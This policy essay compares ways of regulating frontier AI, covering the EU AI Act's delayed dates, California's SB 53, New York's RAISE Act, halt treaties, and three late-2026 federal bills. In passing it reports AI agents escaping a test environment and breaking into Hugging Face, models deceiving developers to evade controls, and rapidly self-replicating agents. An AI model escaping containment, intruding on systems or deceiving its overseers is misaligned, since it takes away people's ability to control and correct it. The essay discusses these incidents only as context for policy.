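| Capacity first (radical optionality) | Reports, evaluations and protection for whistleblowers | Officials judge that the danger has become clear | Quickly, if an agency already has the authority | Better-informed officials, but no new emergency powers |
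| Halt first (treaty proposals) | No development beyond a set limit | The strict rule already applies, and evidence of safety would loosen it | Slowly, because many countries must agree | Development has already stopped |

### Europe's moving dates

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and the EU rushed to modify the Act to cover generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The final law took effect in August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, started in February 2025. The Act began to apply to developers of general-purpose models that August, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later.

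Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, were due to follow in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. If the new dates hold, the rules on hiring will start 80 months after the Commission first proposed them.

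The delay is defensible, because without written standards companies would have had to guess how to comply. But the Union postponed its safeguards because its own preparations were late, not because anyone had found automated hiring safer than lawmakers had feared. Companies went on adopting the technology in the meantime. The same agreement added a ban on tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, which suggests the Union can tighten its law quickly once a harm is visible and has few defenders.

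Some parts of the Act are easier to change than others. The Commission can adjust the threshold of 10^25 operations and can designate a model that falls below it. But *Radical Optionality* points out that the Act's core definitions remain fixed. For example, lawmakers chose to regulate models rather than the companies that make them, and it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one. The Commission has issued guidance on this, but changing the choice to regulate models would take new legislation.

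The advantage of a broad statute is that regulators already have powers to act when something goes wrong. The Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn from Europe without a new law. It would have much less control over an American company that kept the model for its own researchers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running internally in this way.

### Narrow laws and what they grow into

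California first tried a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue the developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

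The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. According to *Radical Optionality*, the final training run of R1's base model apparently cost less than $6 million. California's legislature would have had to pass another bill to change the $100 million threshold.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires much less. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and protect certain employees who warn of catastrophic risks. California can fine a company that breaks these rules, but the law does not let the state block a model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the same shift from liability towards transparency in several state bills.

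New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way after legislators passed it. The version they passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to SB 53. The amended law applies from January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted its own law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. So far, these narrow laws have spread to more states without becoming much more demanding.

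Supporters of a narrow start can fairly reply that the stronger Californian bill achieved nothing, while SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and produces evidence that could justify stronger rules. Critics think transparency is no longer enough. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations asked for binding standards set by the government instead of the companies.

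A weak first law might also use up the political will for a stronger one. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could forestall stronger regulation and might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

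Whether to accept a weak law depends on how likely a strong one is. Suppose a weak law gives 3 units of protection, a strong one gives 10, and having no law gives none. If holding out has a 30 percent chance of producing the strong law, it gives 3 units on average, so accepting the weak law is at least as good even if the strong one then becomes impossible. If the chance is 60 percent, holding out gives 6 units on average, and accepting the weak law is better only if it leaves at least a 43 percent chance of replacing it with the strong one.

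The incidents of summer 2026 probably raised the chance of a strong federal law, but Congress still moves slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills later that month.

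### Build the regulator first

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI want governments to prepare to regulate before they regulate much. Their argument in *Radical Optionality* depends on four assumptions:

- AI might cause a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
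- Building a government's capacity to provide that oversight takes years.

One proposal is for governments to collect confidential reports from developers, publish what is safe to publish, and later add outside audits. Governments would also protect whistleblowers, test models, hire experts, help companies guard their model weights, and share information with allies. The burden on companies would be small. For example, a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

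The strategy is radical mainly in how much governments would spend. Winter and Bullock argue that a measure that is 95 percent likely to be wasted would be worth its cost if it had a 5 percent chance of improving how such a technology arrives. But a 5 percent chance of helping wouldn't justify a 10 percent chance of doing equal harm, so they restrict the argument to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm.

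One objection is that this suits the industry, which could carry on as before while taxpayers paid for the preparations. OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported a larger role for CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government. Companies may support a measure because it is sensible or because they hope it will replace a binding rule. Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules should support the preparations anyway and keep campaigning for those rules. They are right that any stricter rule would need inspectors.

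The worry that governments may never use what they have built is harder to answer. *Radical Optionality* would have governments act once regulation is clearly necessary, but it doesn't specify what would make this clear. The record of government budgets, in which long inaction gives way to overreaction, suggests that officials may wait for a disaster. One remedy, which the essay itself suggests, is an "if-then" rule that takes effect automatically when a stated condition occurs. If Congress had passed a law in 2025 requiring outside testing after any model escaped its test environment, the break-in of July 2026 would have triggered it without another vote.

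The fourth assumption also creates a problem for the strategy. If a government needs three years to build its capacity and the dangerous systems arrive in one, preparation alone will fail. Forecasters who now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 would have good reason to want binding rules while governments are still preparing.

Still, a strict law has little effect if the government lacks the capacity to enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal rules, observed that the blueprint's testing requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed. It added that with roughly five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The work seems manageable. If the five companies each released a model every two months, and testing each model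 took ten people four weeks, the government would need about 27 full-time testers. Paying enough to hire them away from AI companies would be harder.

### Halt first, relax later

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The following month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and have inspectors monitor groups of more than 16 advanced AI chips. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill to ban superintelligence, according to Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns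 mount* (2026).

A halt puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue development. It doesn't depend on officials recognising a danger in time, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the first critical try has to succeed, no later correction could substitute for a halt.

Verification is the first obstacle. Inspectors can find large data centres, which use a lot of power, but would struggle to find 16 chips. They would also have to watch research, because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If that requirement fell by two-thirds every year, then after two years a permitted run of 10^24 operations could achieve what once took 9 × 10^24. The draft treaty therefore restricts some research, but people can do research with equipment that is much harder to spot than a data centre.

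Winter and Bullock object that restrictions in democracies may not reduce the risk, because authoritarian states would almost certainly keep developing AI. This is a strong argument against a halt by one country, but a weaker one against a treaty that includes those states. Their leaders would not want to lose control of AI either, although someone would still have to persuade them to accept inspections. Winter and Bullock also expect powerful AI to prevent some catastrophes, such as a pandemic, so a long halt would leave people without that protection. A ban limited to superintelligence would leave current models available, so most of the lost benefits would be ones that don't yet exist.

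In April 2026, Winter and Bullock thought that proposals this severe had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That may still be true of a treaty, but the politics changed quickly. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive called in September for the industry to slow down, OpenAI joined the pledge and paused training of its most capable models, and leading executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't settle what happens if one company decides to speed up again.

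A temporary halt also needs a way to end. The condition of "broad scientific consensus" leaves open who counts as a scientist, how many must agree and what they must observe. If these questions went unanswered, a halt could last as long as Europe's block on genetically modified crops, but it would become an ordinary pause for testing if the requirements were too easy to meet.

### The federal bills of late 2026

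Three proposals in Congress combine parts of these designs. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by 4 December.

| Proposal | Status | Who tests models | What is distinctive |
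|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced on 23 July; outline of a revised version published on 19 November | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline published on 19 November; not yet introduced | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on the pace of development |

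The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a narrow law that can be expanded later. It developed from a 269-page draft of June 2026 that would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its restrictions on states made it harmful overall. The draft's sponsors introduced a shorter bill seven weeks after the draft, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress.

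The shorter bill would still have prevented states from adding new duties on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's November revision turns the bill into a minimum that states may exceed, but that the full text hadn't appeared by 29 November. CCIA, a technology trade group, says one national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, an estimate that rests on its own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. Companies have a legitimate complaint, since states enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 by CCIA's count. But a federal minimum would let one state try a stricter rule before the whole country adopts it.

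Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is more like a comprehensive statute, with a licensing requirement. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach. Formalising the approach would make it harder for a later president to drop, but also harder to improve.

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the closest to the strategy of small steps. It would let CAISI, the testing centre, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, such as computing power. Computing power is easier to check but a poor guide to abilities. Measurements of the best models' abilities have been too imprecise for enforcing a limit.

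The bill's timetable is its main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most other measures would begin only after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could stop a model but would lack most of the tests and standards that could show when to do so. Since the companies have already started to admit outside assessors, Congress could fill part of the gap by placing evaluators in them at once and leaving the detailed standards for later.

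All three proposals will also lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to start again. Democrats will have a majority in the next House, but so far only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Tools for correcting a law

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. If the law is a safety rule, neglect can remove the protection. An American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004, after ten years, because Congress didn't renew it, and the guns became legal to sell again. Renewal can also become routine when the law grants a government power. Congress put an end date on many of the surveillance powers it created after the attacks of September 2001, then made most of them permanent in 2006. The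 three-year limit in the June draft was a better use of a sunset clause, because inaction by Congress would have given the states their powers back.

Legislators can also let an agency set the thresholds, as the EU did. This would have made SB 1047's $100 million figure easier to change. However, an agency can loosen a threshold as easily as tighten it, and its officials answer to voters only indirectly. The Supreme Court has limited how much Congress can leave to agencies. One compromise is to let the agency tighten a threshold on its own but require a public hearing or a vote before loosening it.

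Lawmakers can learn from incident reports when a rule has failed, if the law covers the right events. The laws in California and New York define most critical incidents by actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, but they also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. The June draft dropped the actual-harm requirement but left out deception, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a company could have disputed whether a harm-based definition covered it. A better definition would include both deception and near misses. American pilots have reported near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, so airlines can learn from those reports without waiting for a crash.

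SB 53 allows 15 days to report most incidents and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, while the amended RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Such reports can help prevent the next incident, but agents whose numbers double every 43 minutes would have doubled many times before an official read about them the next day.

Stopping an incident in progress requires emergency powers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency power as a targeted authority for serious and immediate danger. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for much technology law, also supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

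*Radical Optionality* leaves out a large expansion of emergency powers because a government could use them to punish opponents. It cites the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026, which it describes as an apparent abuse of wartime powers over a contract dispute. One court has since found that a related measure was unconstitutional retaliation, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's main designation, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

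Months is too long for the public to wait for a halt, or for a company to wait for the courts while an order keeps its model offline. A law could let an official stop one named model at once, but make the order expire after 30 days unless a judge who has seen the evidence extends it. A mistaken halt would then last a month.

### Are laws easier to reverse than deployments?

In principle, laws are easier to reverse than the release of model weights, because a legislature can repeal any statute but nobody can recall published weights. Executive orders are even easier to undo. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office, and that ended the proposed reporting rule too. Because the rule was so easy to reverse, the government never built up the expertise it was meant to provide.

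Statutes are much more durable. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so Winter and Bullock expect that a broad ban on state AI laws would be very hard to repeal and that Congress might put nothing in its place. The Senate rejected a ten-year version of such a ban by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. The American system of government-approved air fares, for example, began in 1938 and lasted until Congress voted to dismantle it forty years later. Rules become harder to repeal as people build careers and businesses around them, just as they do around an AI model.

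Repealing a law doesn't undo what happened while it was in force. Legislators can't recall model weights that a company published under a lenient law, or save patients who died while a strict law kept a useful medical model off the market. A legislature that is unsure how strict to be can therefore set stricter requirements for publishing a model's weights than for offering the same model on the company's own computers, where a regulator can still switch it off.
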